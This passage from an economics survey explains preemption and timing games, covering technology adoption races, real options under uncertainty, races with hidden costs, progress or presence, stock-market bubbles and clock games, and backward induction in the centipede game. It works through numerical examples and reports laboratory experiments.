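For the value of waiting to be lost entirely, the threat to preempt must also cost nothing. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, cite a 1988 paper by Mills in which firms have to invest in separate steps. A firm then has to spend money before its threat is credible, and equilibrium profits can be almost as high as a monopolist's.

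Doubt about whether the technology works can end the race. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) models two firms, where the first adoption reveals whether the technology works. The leader pays for the technology either way, while the follower pays only if it has seen the technology succeed. In the paper's example, leading has no advantage at any date if the chance of success is below 75 per cent. The first adopter then chooses its date without fear of preemption, and the second does better than the first. Hoppe finds that a small fall in the chance of success can make both firms' payoffs jump upward, because it turns a race into a waiting game.

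The cost of development has a similar effect when firms are improving a product before launch. In work by Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube, covered in Hoppe's survey, the firms always race if quality improves over time at no cost, but each prefers to go second if each year of development is expensive enough.

### Late joint adoption

In the example, adopting together is never worth more than 1.25, so neither firm would give up a chance to lead for it. This changes if the firms have existing profits to protect.

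Suppose, with everything else unchanged, that each firm earns 0.8 a year while neither has adopted and loses this income when its rival adopts first. Leader and follower both receive the 0.8 until the first adoption, so the difference between their payoffs does not change. A race would still begin at 2.9 years and give each firm 3.25. But the most a leader can now get is 7.3, by adopting at 12.0 years, while adopting together at 30 years gives each firm 8.05. A firm that expects its rival to wait until then therefore has no reason to move earlier.

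The value of joint adoption reaches 7.3 at 14.1 years and peaks at 30 years, so any joint date in between is an equilibrium. In this example, such equilibria exist whenever existing profits are at least 0.5 a year. They fit Fudenberg and Tirole's condition that the gain from preempting must be small, since with existing profits of 0.8 a year, a leader adds 1.2 a year to its income instead of 2.

Firms entering a new market have no existing profits there to protect, and *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* shows why this rules out joint waiting. If a rival's entry takes nothing from a firm that is still outside, delaying the first entry cannot raise the follower's payoff, so a firm that can earn more by leading now will not wait in order to follow later.

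The race is still an equilibrium alongside joint adoption, so the firms need a reason to expect one rather than the other. Fudenberg and Tirole argue that if one equilibrium is better for everybody than all the others, it is the most reasonable one to expect. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, use the same test to choose among equilibria in games where payoffs may rise and fall several times. The firms need no contract, since each wants to wait if the other does.

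However, a firm should wait only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The confidence required is highest at 9.2 years, when a firm gets 7.1 by adopting, 6.05 if it waits and its rival adopts immediately, and 8.05 if both hold out to the end. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the firm thinks the chance that its rival will hold out is above 52.5 per cent. A firm with moderate doubts would be right to adopt, so the firms may not wait, even though both would gain if they did.

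Joint adoption is not good for customers either. Each firm would get 8 by never adopting, so the joint plan to adopt in year 30 is barely different from an understanding that neither firm will adopt.

### Three or more firms

Fudenberg and Tirole found that rent equalisation does not extend to groups of more than two firms. After the first of two firms adopts, the other only has to choose its own best date. But if there are three firms, the remaining two still have to play a timing game against each other, and the leader's payoff depends on how they play it.

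Smirnov and Wait point out that with three firms, the payoff to adopting first can jump from one moment to the next. If the first firm adopts early, the other two may race to adopt, so it soon faces a competitor. If it adopts slightly later, adopting before the other may have become less attractive to the remaining two, so they wait and adopt together, and the first firm keeps its advantage for years. The first firm's payoff therefore jumps up at the date when the other two switch from racing to waiting, and it can go from below the followers' payoff to above it without ever being equal. The firm that adopts at that date earns more than the others, which cannot profitably adopt a moment earlier because that would set off the race.

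Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler restore equal payoffs for any number of firms by assuming that a firm's profit before it invests stays constant, no matter how many rivals have invested. This assumption rules out late joint adoption of the kind described above, and it means that the payoff from following doesn't depend on when the earlier firms moved. They also use a random draw to rule out collisions, but the firms that lose the draw can still decide to invest at the same instant.

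Firms may still invest together in this model, but only by choice. In an example with three firms and the same discount rate and costs as before, a sole adopter earns 2 a year, each of two adopters earns 1.6, and each of three earns 1. The last firm adopts at 13.9 years. The other two compete to be second instead of third, which brings the second adoption forward to 6.0 years.

A firm that wants the market to itself for a while must therefore adopt before 6.0 years. But until 6.9 years, delaying by a year saves more than the 2 a sole adopter would earn in that year, because the technology is getting cheaper and payment comes later. No firm wants to adopt alone that early, so two firms adopt together at 6.0 years, the third waits until 13.9, and they each earn 1.25.

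If each of two adopters earned 1.4 instead of 1.6, the firms would compete less to be second, and a period as the only adopter would be worth having. The three firms would adopt at 6.0, 8.0 and 13.9 years, again with equal payoffs. The first two adoptions coincide only if two adopters earn at least 1.5 each.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler find the investment dates by working back from the last adopter. At each step, they compare the next firm's date with the date the current firm would choose if it could keep its profit for ever. If the next firm's date is earlier, the two firms invest at the same time. With more firms, groups of any size can invest together at any point in the order except the end.

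An additional competitor can thus delay the first adoption. With profits of 2 and 1.6 and no third firm, the two adoptions would come at 5.1 and 9.2 years. The third firm makes it more urgent to be second, so the first adopter can expect less time alone, which makes being first less attractive.

Several studies have found that firms adopt a new technology faster once a rival has adopted it, for example with cash machines in banks and optical scanners in grocery shops. The researchers took this as a sign that firms or customers learn from early adopters. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler argue that preemption alone could produce the same pattern. An observer could also use their model to estimate from this pattern how much a second adopter reduces the first one's profit. In the example, seeing two firms adopt together would imply a reduction of no more than a quarter.

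Direct evidence of preemption in technology adoption is thin. Hoppe cites a study by Genesove of American newspapers that could switch to offset presses in the 1960s. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt, as one would expect if fear of a rival speeds adoption. But Karshenas and Stoneman found little sign that the order of adoption mattered for computer-controlled machine tools in Britain. Some technologies also spread very slowly. The basic oxygen furnace for making steel dates from 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964.

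### When profits are uncertain

So far, firms have waited because the cost was falling, but uncertainty is another reason to wait. A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment can see how the market develops and stay out if it turns bad. Economists call such an opportunity a real option, by analogy with a financial option. The value of being able to wait can be so large that a lone firm should often put off an investment that would already make money on average.

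In the market-entry example from the previous section, entry costs 100 and a firm earns x a year with a rival in the market and 2x alone. At the volatility used there, about 22 per cent a year, a firm with no possible rival breaks even on average if it enters at x = 2.5, but it does best to wait until x reaches 5. Before then, its opportunity to enter is worth 4x². A leader that could not be preempted, but would have a follower later, would also enter at 5, and its opportunity would be worth 2x². With preemption, the first firm enters at 3.3 and each firm's opportunity is worth x².

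The same calculation for other volatilities gives the following results.

| Annual volatility | Lone firm enters at x = | First of two enters at x = | Second enters at x = | Value to each of two firms, as a share of a lone firm's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 3.75 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 12.5% |
| 22% | 5 | 3.3 | 10 | 25% |
| 37% | 7.5 | 4.7 | 15 | 35% |

Preemption reduces the value of waiting but does not eliminate it. The first firm still enters above the break-even level of 2.5, and it waits longer when the market is more volatile. This is because a firm that loses the race can still watch the market and enter later. Greater volatility makes that option more valuable, so both firms are in less of a hurry to enter first.

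If the second firm gets nothing, this protection disappears. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, notes that identical firms would then invest as soon as they expected any profit, the rule that real-options theory was meant to replace.

Her own model lies between these cases. Two firms can pay for research towards the same patent, whose value fluctuates. A firm that has paid makes the discovery at a constant rate per year, so the second to start can still win. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent, the volatility is again 22 per cent, and each active firm has a discovery rate of 10 per cent a year. Under Weeds's formulas, a lone firm starts research when the patent is worth 3 times the cost of the project. With two firms, the first starts at 1.7 times the cost and the second at 3.75 times. The first firm's threshold is close to a lone firm's break-even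 level of 1.5, and each firm's opportunity is worth only about 15 per cent of what a lone firm's would be.

The size of the loss depends on the discovery rate. If discovery is very slow, one firm's research hardly affects the other, and both wait almost as long as a lone firm would. If discovery is almost immediate, the leader starts as soon as it can break even, and the option to wait is worth nothing to it.

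Weeds also finds cases in which rivalry makes firms wait longer. When one firm starts research, the other's option to wait loses value because the patent may be gone before it acts, so it responds quickly. A firm that foresees this may prefer not to start the race. If both firms reason this way, they start together, later than a lone firm would. This is the counterpart of late joint adoption, and Weeds relies on the same argument that firms will settle on the equilibrium they both prefer. Joint delay becomes more likely as volatility or the interest rate rises, or as the discovery rate falls.

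Steven Grenadier applied the theory of preemption under uncertainty to property development in 1996. His developers also face a construction delay, but according to *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, this doesn't change the mathematical form of the problem. But the prediction that firms will hurry depends on an advantage to being first. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023) give the second entrant lower costs and find that firms randomise and enter much later. They also find that a rise in demand can make entry less likely.

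### What uncertainty changes

Rent equalisation now holds only on average, so the two firms can end up with very different payoffs. In the entry example, the leader enters at x = 3.3, when both roles have an expected value of about 11. If the market then shrinks, the leader has spent 100 on a poor investment and the follower has lost nothing. If the market grows slowly, the leader may have it to itself for years.

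A more basic difference is that demand can fall, whereas time only moves forwards. In the adoption game with existing profits, firms that get past the years when a race could start no longer risk one, and can wait for the best joint date. With uncertain demand, both firms may want to wait for the market to improve even when it is already good enough that a rival would follow any entrant at once. If demand drops instead, it may return to the range where a leader would have the market to itself, and a race breaks out. Steg's 2016 version of *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* criticises earlier work, including Grenadier's, for claiming that waiting is optimal without accounting for this risk.

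*Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2018) studies a case in which this risk affects behaviour even before a race is near. Two firms share a market in which competition leaves them no profit. Either can pay to move to a new market, which would give each firm a market to itself. If the new market is better by more than the cost of moving, both want to leave first. If the old market is better, each wants the other to leave. Profits in both markets fluctuate, so the firms can switch repeatedly between wanting to leave first and wanting the other to leave.

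If a race breaks out, each firm can again expect only the follower's payoff. A firm still hoping its rival will leave must therefore consider the risk that both markets will decline, the old one faster, and start a race at a bad moment. Steg and Thijssen show that this risk makes firms willing to leave earlier than they would without the threat of preemption, even while staying behind would still be the better role.

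## Races against rivals whose position is hidden

In the races described so far, the players usually know each other's payoffs, so a player who wants to be unpredictable has to randomise. A player with private information can be unpredictable without randomising. Suppose an investor will launch a project as soon as its value is 8 above their own cost. The rule is definite, but a rival who does not know the cost cannot work out the launch date, so cannot plan to move just before it. Two investors with different costs will also almost never move at the same instant, so modellers do not need a coin toss or an intensity to deal with collisions.

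### Hidden costs

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) study several investors who can each seize the same opportunity. Its value V fluctuates at random but tends to rise, and the opportunity may expire at any moment. The first investor to act gets V minus their own cost C, and the others get nothing. Each investor knows their own cost but only the probability distribution of the others' costs.

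An investor with no rivals does best to wait until V reaches β/(β − 1) times their cost. The number β is greater than 1 and depends on how fast the value tends to grow, how much it fluctuates and how soon the opportunity is likely to expire. An investor with a cost of 50 waits until V reaches 75 if β is 3, or 90 if β is 2.25.

With n rivals, each investor still waits for V to reach a threshold, V(C), but now a higher threshold also gives rivals with slightly higher costs a chance to move first. At the best threshold, the gain and the risks balance:

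V′(C) × [1/(V − C) − β/V] = n × h(C)/(1 − H(C))

H(C) is the probability that a rival's cost is below C, and h(C) is the density of that cost. In the square brackets, 1/(V − C) is the percentage gain in profit from a slightly higher threshold, and β/V is the percentage loss from the longer wait. The right side is the risk that one of the rivals moves first. An investor with the highest possible cost cannot wait for a profit, because every rival would move sooner, so V = C at that cost. Anderson and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution under this condition.

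If the opportunity never expired and delay cost nothing, the term β/V would disappear. The equation would then be the standard one for a first-price auction, such as one in which builders submit sealed bids for a contract and the lowest bidder gets the job at the price it bid. A builder who asks for more earns more from winning but wins less often. In the race, the threshold takes the place of the bid. If all costs up to a maximum C_U are equally likely, the solution is

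V = (nC + C_U)/(n + 1)

With three investors and costs between 50 and 80, an investor with a cost of 50 waits until V reaches 60, and one with a cost of 65 waits until 70.

The risk of expiry makes investors hurry more, so these figures are upper bounds. Solving the full equation numerically for a cost of 50 gives a threshold of about 57.6 if β is 3 and 58.2 if β is 2.25. The same change in β raises a lone investor's threshold from 75 to 90, but it makes almost no difference once there are two rivals.

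### An experiment with three investors

Anderson and colleagues tested these predictions with 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. According to their 2008 working paper, each student played 10 rounds alone, 25 in randomly formed groups of three, and 10 more alone. The group rounds produced 600 three-investor markets. Costs were equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 80. The value started at 50 and moved up or down by 3 per cent five times a second, and students pressed the space bar to invest. Half the students played with β at about 3 and the other half at about 2.25. In the group rounds, students learned only afterwards whether somebody had invested before them.

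As predicted, students invested at lower values when they had competitors. The median was about 80 or 87 when they were alone, depending on β, and 66 or 67 in groups of three. The difference between the two values of β was statistically significant only for students playing alone. The investor with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time, and the one with the highest cost less than 5 per cent. When the investor with the middle cost beat the one with the lowest, their costs typically differed by only 2.5, compared with an average gap of 7.5.

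Students playing alone mostly invested well before the theoretically optimal time. The experiment therefore understates how much value a perfectly patient investor would lose to competition.

The theory also predicts that an investor's markup, the gap between threshold and cost, falls by about 1 for every increase of 3 in cost, but the students tended to use the same markup at every cost. The predicted pattern appeared only when the researchers gave more weight to rounds with more money at stake, and the published article calls the support for this prediction "more qualified". In simulations against two equilibrium players, an investor who ignored cost and used the best constant markup lost less than one cent a round by doing so.

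Markups also fell as the rounds went on, which the theory does not predict. They started at about 7 or 8, close to the equilibrium for players who are restricted to constant markups, and fell by 0.1 to 0.2 a round. The best constant markup against the students' actual play was 7.5, so with practice the students came to race harder than was good for them.

### Hidden progress

*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models a race between two firms, each with an innovation that improves over time in random jumps its rival cannot see. Each firm pays a running cost to stay in the race and can end it at any time by patenting what it has. All it knows about its rival is that the rival has not patented yet.

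In these equilibria, a firm patents when the quality of its innovation exceeds a threshold that falls over time. At the start, neither firm is likely to have made much progress, so each can wait for a better result. Later, a rival still in the race has had more time to make progress and is more likely to be close to patenting, so each firm accepts a lower-quality innovation. The falling threshold also makes the problem solvable, because a firm can work out its rival's likely progress from the current threshold and ignore earlier ones.

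If the firms could see each other's progress, each would try to preempt the other by moving earlier, with a weaker innovation, and the race would usually end sooner. Hiding progress prevents this because a firm can't tell whether its rival is near the threshold. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that leaks of research results could therefore lead firms to patent smaller advances, and that this may help explain why American patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s.

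Stronger patents can delay the disclosure of innovations. They make the firm's current innovation more valuable, which is a reason to patent now, but they also make any improved version more valuable, which is a reason to wait. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the second effect is larger when research is expensive enough relative to the development of innovations.

Hidden progress also brings the firms' timing closer to what they would choose if they shared their results and profits. When each firm's payoff depends only on its own innovation, competing firms still patent too early to maximize their joint profit, but later than they would without secrecy. The public may lose from this delay because it waits longer to learn what the firms have discovered.

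### Hidden presence

An academic with a new idea may not know whether anyone else is working on it. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) models this situation with two players who each enter the game at a random, secret time. A player who has entered can move whenever they like. The first to move gets a payoff that rises for a while and then falls, and the other gets nothing.

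Suppose publishing an idea in year t is worth t − 1 until year 5, when the value peaks at 4 and then declines. A researcher with no possible rival would wait until year 5. If two researchers had the idea from the start and each knew the other had it, preemption would bring publication forward to year 1, when it is worth nothing.

Now suppose each researcher gets the idea at a rate of 0.5 a year and cannot tell whether the other has it. From year 3 onwards, the risk that the other gets the idea and publishes is greater than the percentage growth in the value of publishing, so anyone who gets the idea publishes immediately. Researchers who get it earlier would like to wait, but if they all waited until year 3, each would do better to publish just before then. In equilibrium, their publication dates are spread between about year 1.45 and year 3. Publishing at the start of this period is worth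 0.45 and carries no risk of being second. Publishing at year 3 is worth 2 if the other has not published, but there is a 78 per cent chance that the other already has, so the average value is also 0.45.

The table shows what happens at other rates.

| Rate at which each researcher gets the idea, per year | Earliest publication (years) | Researchers publish as soon as they have the idea from (years) | Expected payoff of a researcher who has the idea early |
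|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 5 | 2.43 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.14 |

Waiting keeps some of its value because a rival who may not exist is less of a threat than one who certainly does. As the rate approaches zero, a researcher behaves like the first adopter in Reinganum's model, who need not fear preemption. As the rate grows without limit, the outcome approaches that of Fudenberg and Tirole's model, where the race eliminates the entire advantage of leading.

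In one equilibrium, the time at which a researcher gets the idea determines when they publish. At a rate of 0.5, a researcher who has the idea from the start publishes at 1.45 years, one who gets it after a year publishes at 1.74 years, and one who gets it after two years publishes at 2.21 years. Bobtcheff and Mariotti find this unattractive because two researchers who both have the idea face the same choice from then on but behave differently. They prefer an equilibrium in which everyone who has the idea at a given time behaves the same way, which requires researchers to randomise when they publish. They prove that every equilibrium gives the same distribution of publication dates, so the choice of equilibrium does not affect the predictions.

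Competition is fiercest at the start of the stretch. In the example, a researcher who has seen no publication by year 1.45 faces a risk of 2.2 a year that the rival will publish, but this falls to 0.5 by year 3. If ideas come faster as a field matures, the risk then rises again. Bobtcheff and Mariotti therefore predict that patenting in a field will first fall and then rise.

The model can also be interpreted in terms of reputation. A player benefits if the rival believes that nobody else is in the game, because the rival then waits longer. In Hendricks's related model, a firm's ability to lead is fixed from the start, so a firm that can lead can keep pretending that it can't. Here, a player may enter at any time, so pretending to be absent becomes less convincing as the years pass.

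### Traders who learn of a bubble one after another

In a stock-market bubble, a trader earns more by holding on while the price keeps rising above what the stock is worth, but those who have not sold when the bubble bursts lose the excess. In the lecture notes *Bubbles and Crashes*, Levin (2006) explains that many economists doubted such bubbles could last because they expected well-informed traders to spot the mispricing and push the price back down.

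*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) shows that a bubble can persist even after traders learn that a stock is overpriced. At some random date, the price begins to exceed the stock's true value. The traders find out one after another, and none knows how many others found out earlier. No single trader can burst the bubble. It collapses when enough of them have sold, or eventually for some other reason. Only those who sell before the collapse get the high price.

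In Brunnermeier's lecture slides on the model, the bubble bursts immediately if all the traders learn of it at the same time, because each would want to sell just before the others, as in any race with a known rival. But if awareness spreads over 90 days, a trader who learns of the bubble on day 100 knows only that it began between days 10 and 100. Some other trader may not learn of it until day 190, and that trader would have to allow for another who learns on day 280. The traders therefore have no shared last date from which to reason backward.

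A trader still has to decide how long to hold on. As in the section on randomising, the trader should sell when the growth of the price no longer makes up for the risk of a crash. Suppose the price grows by 2 per cent a day, the bubble has a 1 per cent chance of starting each day, awareness of it spreads over 90 days, and it bursts when half of a very large number of traders have sold. A trader about to sell then faces a 2.8 per cent risk of a crash each day, and is willing to run that risk until a crash would wipe out about 72 per cent of the price. Each trader therefore waits 19.5 days after becoming aware of the bubble, which bursts 64.5 days after it began, with the price at 3.6 times the true value.

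If awareness spreads over only 50 days, traders wait 4 days and the bubble lasts 29. The other traders' sales are closer together, so each trader faces a higher risk that the bubble will burst in the next moment. Abreu and Brunnermeier add that news can have an effect out of proportion to its content because it lets traders coordinate their sales. A report that contains nothing new about the company could burst the bubble if every trader sees it at the same moment.

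### The number of traders and the effect of seeing sales

*Clock games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2010) replaces the infinitely many traders with a finite number of players, so that the game can be tested in a laboratory. Each player's "clock" starts when they receive a private signal that the price exceeds the true value. The first few players to sell get the price at which they sold. The game then ends, and the rest get the true value. When players cannot see each other's sales, the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, in which each player waits the same length of time after their signal before selling.

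A player waits longer when there are more places among the successful sellers, and less when more players compete for them. The total number of players matters even if the share who can sell successfully stays the same. With six players, three places and signals spread over 90 periods, each player waits 23 periods, compared with 19.5 in the market with a very large number of traders. Signals tend to be further apart in a small group, so a player who waits another moment is less likely to lose the last place in that moment.

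If sales are visible, the first one makes all the remaining players try to sell immediately. They infer from it that the seller had received a signal, so they all know that the price is too high and that the others know it too. With six players and three places, the remaining five compete for two places, so each has a two-in-five chance of succeeding.

Making sales visible has two opposing effects on the first seller. The rush begins with the first sale instead of the third, so waiting is riskier. But a player who is not first may still get the high price, so there is less to lose by not being first. Brunnermeier and Morgan calculate that, with these six players, visible sales shorten the first seller's wait if signals are spread over more than about 60 periods and lengthen it otherwise. With a very large number of traders, the first effect completely outweighs the second. Brunnermeier and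 Morgan point out in an earlier, 2006 version of the paper that nobody would then wait at all, so the bubble in the Abreu and Brunnermeier model depends on traders not seeing each other sell.

The experiment used 192 students at Berkeley in 16 sessions, most with 45 rounds. In each round, six traders each held one unit of an asset whose price rose by 2 per cent every half-second, and the round ended once three had sold. Students in pilot sessions had listened for other people's mouse clicks, so in the main experiment traders sold by moving the pointer over a button without clicking. The table compares the predictions with the average results from round 21 onwards, when behaviour had become more stable. All figures are in half-second periods.

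| | Signals over 90 periods, sales hidden | Signals over 50 periods, sales hidden | Signals over 90 periods, sales visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of bubble, predicted | 62 | 26 | 28 |
| Length of bubble, observed | 43 | 26 | 32 |
| Wait after signal, predicted | 23 | 5 | 14 (first seller) |
| First seller's wait, observed | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Third seller's wait, observed | 12 | 7 | not comparable |
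| Gap between second and third sale, predicted | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Gap between second and third sale, observed | 15 | 9 | 2 |

The students waited longer when signals were more spread out, and sold in a rush when they could see each other's sales. But with hidden sales and widely spread signals, they waited much less than the theory predicts. Part of the difference arises because the researchers could observe the wait only for students who managed to sell, and the most patient students often did not. Some of the rest reflects real impatience or error, since some students sold before receiving any signal. In more than 10 per cent of the rounds with widely spread signals, three students had sold before the price exceeded the true value.

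Making sales visible did not significantly change how long the first seller waited, though the theory predicted a drop from 23 periods to 14. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about the rush more strongly than the prediction about the wait before it. Every market had six traders, so the experiment does not test the effect of group size.

### Results that arrive late

A competitor may also have to act without knowing whether the race is already lost. In drug development, the median time from the first human trial to marketing approval is 7.3 years, so a company starting a trial today may lose to one that began years ago. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a research race in which everyone can see who invests, but each investment produces its result only after a fixed delay. Investors arrive one after another, and each decides how much to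 invest. Only the first success earns a reward, and success may be impossible.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that success is possible. If it is, full investment produces successes at a rate of 0.5 a year, and each result takes three years to arrive. Suppose also that investing is worthwhile only if there is at least a 40 per cent chance that success is possible and nobody else succeeds first. Everyone invests fully at first. After 1.4 years, so many earlier projects are under way that this chance has fallen to 40 per cent, and investment stops.

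Investment starts again in year 3, when the first results are due. If they are failures, success looks less likely, but a new investor also has fewer projects ahead of it, and the second effect is larger. Investment resumes at 80 per cent of its original level, falls to 67 per cent by year 4.4, and then stops until year 6. If results came without a delay, investors would invest fully until they became too pessimistic and then stop for good.

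Klein and colleagues find that the breaks become longer and more frequent as the delay grows, and disappear if the delay is short enough. This could explain some of the uneven research spending economists have observed in company data, although firms can also invest in bursts for other reasons. A slower race is not necessarily efficient. In the model, a single funding agency would invest the same total amount but spread it differently, to fund fewer projects that could duplicate each other.

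### When secrecy slows the race

Hiding a player's progress, existence or date of awareness slows the race, because it spreads out the dates at which a rival might move. Hiding costs need not slow it. If the three investors in Anderson and colleagues' model knew each other's costs, the one with the lowest cost could safely wait until V was about to reach the next-lowest cost. An investor with a cost of 50 would then act at 60 on average, which is also the threshold in the auction without expiry, so hiding costs would not change the average value at which that investor acts.

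When the opportunity might expire, hiding costs speeds up the race slightly. If costs are public, an investor with a cost of 50 almost always prefers to wait until the last safe moment, despite this risk. If costs are hidden, no moment is known to be safe, so the risk of expiry leads the investor to act sooner, at about 58 instead of 60.

Hiding the moves themselves can speed up a race or slow it down, depending on what a rival would do after seeing one. In the duels described earlier, silence can make the first shot come sooner, because a rival who does not hear a miss cannot take advantage of it. In the bubble, a visible sale alerts the other traders and starts the rush, so hiding sales makes the bubble last longer.

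A slower race does not always leave the players better off. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) studies two firms that are considering the same risky project and may each discover that it is bad. When such discoveries are private, a firm whose rival has not yet invested must consider that the rival may have seen bad news. This is a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction's winner to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Each firm therefore waits for more evidence before investing, but preemption still drives the expected profit from investing down to zero, whether the bad news is private or public.

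## Whether real players reason back from the deadline

Reasoning back from a deadline can take many steps, and each player has to trust the other to follow them too. Economists have mainly used the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, to test whether people reason this way. Its name comes from a version with 100 moves.

### A short centipede

Two players, A and B, take turns, starting with A. The game begins with two piles of coins, one of 4 and one of 1. On each turn, a player can take the larger pile and leave the smaller one to the other player, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles both piles and gives the other player the turn. If nobody has taken a pile after four moves, A gets the larger one.

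| Game ends when | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A takes at move 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B takes at move 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A takes at move 3 | 16 | 4 |
| B takes at move 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Both have passed every time | 64 | 16 |

At move 4, B gets 32 by taking and 16 by passing, so B takes. At move 3, A would therefore get only 8 by passing, and takes 16. At move 2, B would get 4 by passing, and takes 8. At move 1, A would get 2 by passing, and takes 4. The game ends at the first move with the players sharing 5 coins, when they could have shared 80.

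The players never move at the same time, so neither has to randomise. But each still wants to take just before the other does.

A's choice at move 1 depends heavily on what A expects B to do. If A passes and plans to take at move 3, A gets 2 if B takes at move 2 and 16 if B passes. Passing is better unless A thinks B's chance of taking is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

### Does rationality require taking at once?

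Robert Aumann proved in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995) that A will take at once if the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both are rational, both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. Aumann's rational player never keeps to a plan when they know that another would give them a higher payoff, at any of their moves, including those the game will not reach.

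If B is rational, B takes at move 4. If A knows this, A takes at move 3. If B knows that A knows it, B takes at move 2, and if A knows that too, A takes at move 1. The proof requires another layer of knowledge for each extra move in the game.

Philip Reny asked what B should think if A passes anyway, in work published shortly before Aumann's paper, and Ken Binmore asked the same question in a 1996 response to it. Aumann's assumptions rule this pass out, so B has to give up at least one of them. Perhaps A is not rational, or doubts that B is. If B now thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that A will pass again at move 3, B does better to pass at move 2. A may foresee this and pass at move 1 for that reason, which would make the pass a sensible choice.

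Reny showed that rationality cannot remain common knowledge in the centipede game once A has passed. So the argument about what B does at move 2 relies on an assumption that would be false if the game reached that move.

Aumann answered that his theorem applies to players whose rationality is common knowledge at the start. Under that condition A takes, so B never has to interpret a pass. He also accepted that real players rarely meet the condition, and that taking at once can be irrational when they don't. But A takes only because of what B would do after a pass, so B's interpretation of a pass matters even when A takes. Aumann's theorem settles that interpretation by holding B's original knowledge fixed.

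Other theorists have defended backward induction by specifying how B should interpret unexpected moves. Reinhard Selten treated them as slips of the hand. If B thinks A passed by accident, B learns nothing from the pass about what A will do at move 3, so B takes. An accident is a plausible explanation for one pass but much less so after the same player has passed five times.

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi assume that B keeps believing A is rational as long as some sensible plan could explain A's moves. Passing at move 1 makes sense if A hoped that B would pass too and planned to take at move 3. So if A passes, B expects A to take at move 3 and therefore takes at move 2. A foresees this and takes at move 1.

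Aumann's theorem gives a condition under which rational players take at once. Reny and Binmore show that rationality alone does not require a player to take, because the right choice also depends on how the other player would interpret a pass, so someone who passes in an experiment has not necessarily made a mistake.

### How a small chance of a cooperative rival delays taking

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the rival can stop the unravelling. They studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player always does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the number of rounds is known, backward induction implies that nobody ever cooperates. They found that selfish players may cooperate until near the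 end if there is a small chance that one player is the kind who returns cooperation.

The same mechanism works in the four-move centipede. Suppose A is selfish and there is a 5 per cent chance that B is a cooperative person who always passes. Otherwise B is selfish too, and A cannot tell which type B is.

1. At move 4, a selfish B takes.
2. At move 3, A gets 16 by taking. By passing, A gets 64 if B is cooperative and 8 if B is selfish. Passing is worthwhile if the chance that B is cooperative has risen to at least 1/7.
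3. At move 2, a selfish B would like to pass for cooperative. But if a selfish B always passed, a pass would tell A nothing, the chance would stay at 5 per cent, and A would take at move 3. If a selfish B never passed, a pass would prove that B was cooperative. A would then pass too, and a selfish B would regret not having passed.
4. A selfish B therefore randomises, and passes just often enough for a pass to raise the chance to exactly 1/7. B then passes 35 per cent of the time overall, made up of 5 per cent real cooperators and 30 per cent imitators.
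5. At move 3, A passes with probability 1/7. This makes a selfish B indifferent between taking 8 at move 2 and gambling on getting 32 later.
6. At move 1, A gets 4 by taking. By passing, A gets 2 with probability 65 per cent and an expected 16 otherwise, which averages 6.9. So A passes.

So a 5 per cent chance of cooperation is enough to make A always pass at move 1. Most of the passing at move 2 comes from selfish players who want to keep seeming cooperative.

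In this game, A passes at move 1 if the chance that B is cooperative is above 1/49, or about 2 per cent. If the game had two more moves, a chance above 1/343 would be enough. So less doubt is enough to keep selfish players waiting in longer games, where Aumann's argument also requires more layers of knowledge to show that they will take.

### What people do in the centipede

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992), students played this game for money, with piles that started at 40 and 10 cents in the standard version. About 7 per cent of the four-move games ended at the first move, 36 per cent at the second, 37 per cent at the third and 15 per cent at the fourth. In the other 5 per cent, neither player took. Caltech's magazine reported that only one of the 138 subjects took at every opportunity.

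When player A passed at move 1, player B took at move 2 only about 38 per cent of the time, far below the 86 per cent that would have justified A in taking immediately. A would have earned more than a dollar on average by passing and then taking at move 3 if B also passed, compared with 40 cents for taking at move 1.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results with a version of the reputation model. If subjects believe there is a small chance the other player is an altruist, they randomise in the early rounds and become more likely to take as the piles grow, as the students did. The model fits the data well with altruists making up only about 5 per cent of players.

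Reputation does not fully explain why players pass. In the example above, a selfish B always takes at the last move, yet in the experiment about a quarter of the players who reached that move passed, which cost them half their money. Some may have been generous, and others may have made mistakes. EconPort, an online teaching resource, suggests that some subjects try out strategies or press the wrong key.

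Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Constant-Sum Centipede Games*, tested whether generosity explains passing by keeping the total payoff fixed. Passing could then no longer make the players better off as a pair, and taking at once was also the fair outcome. Subjects still often passed. A little altruism could explain the passing in the original game but explains it poorly here, so errors or limited reasoning must account for some of it.

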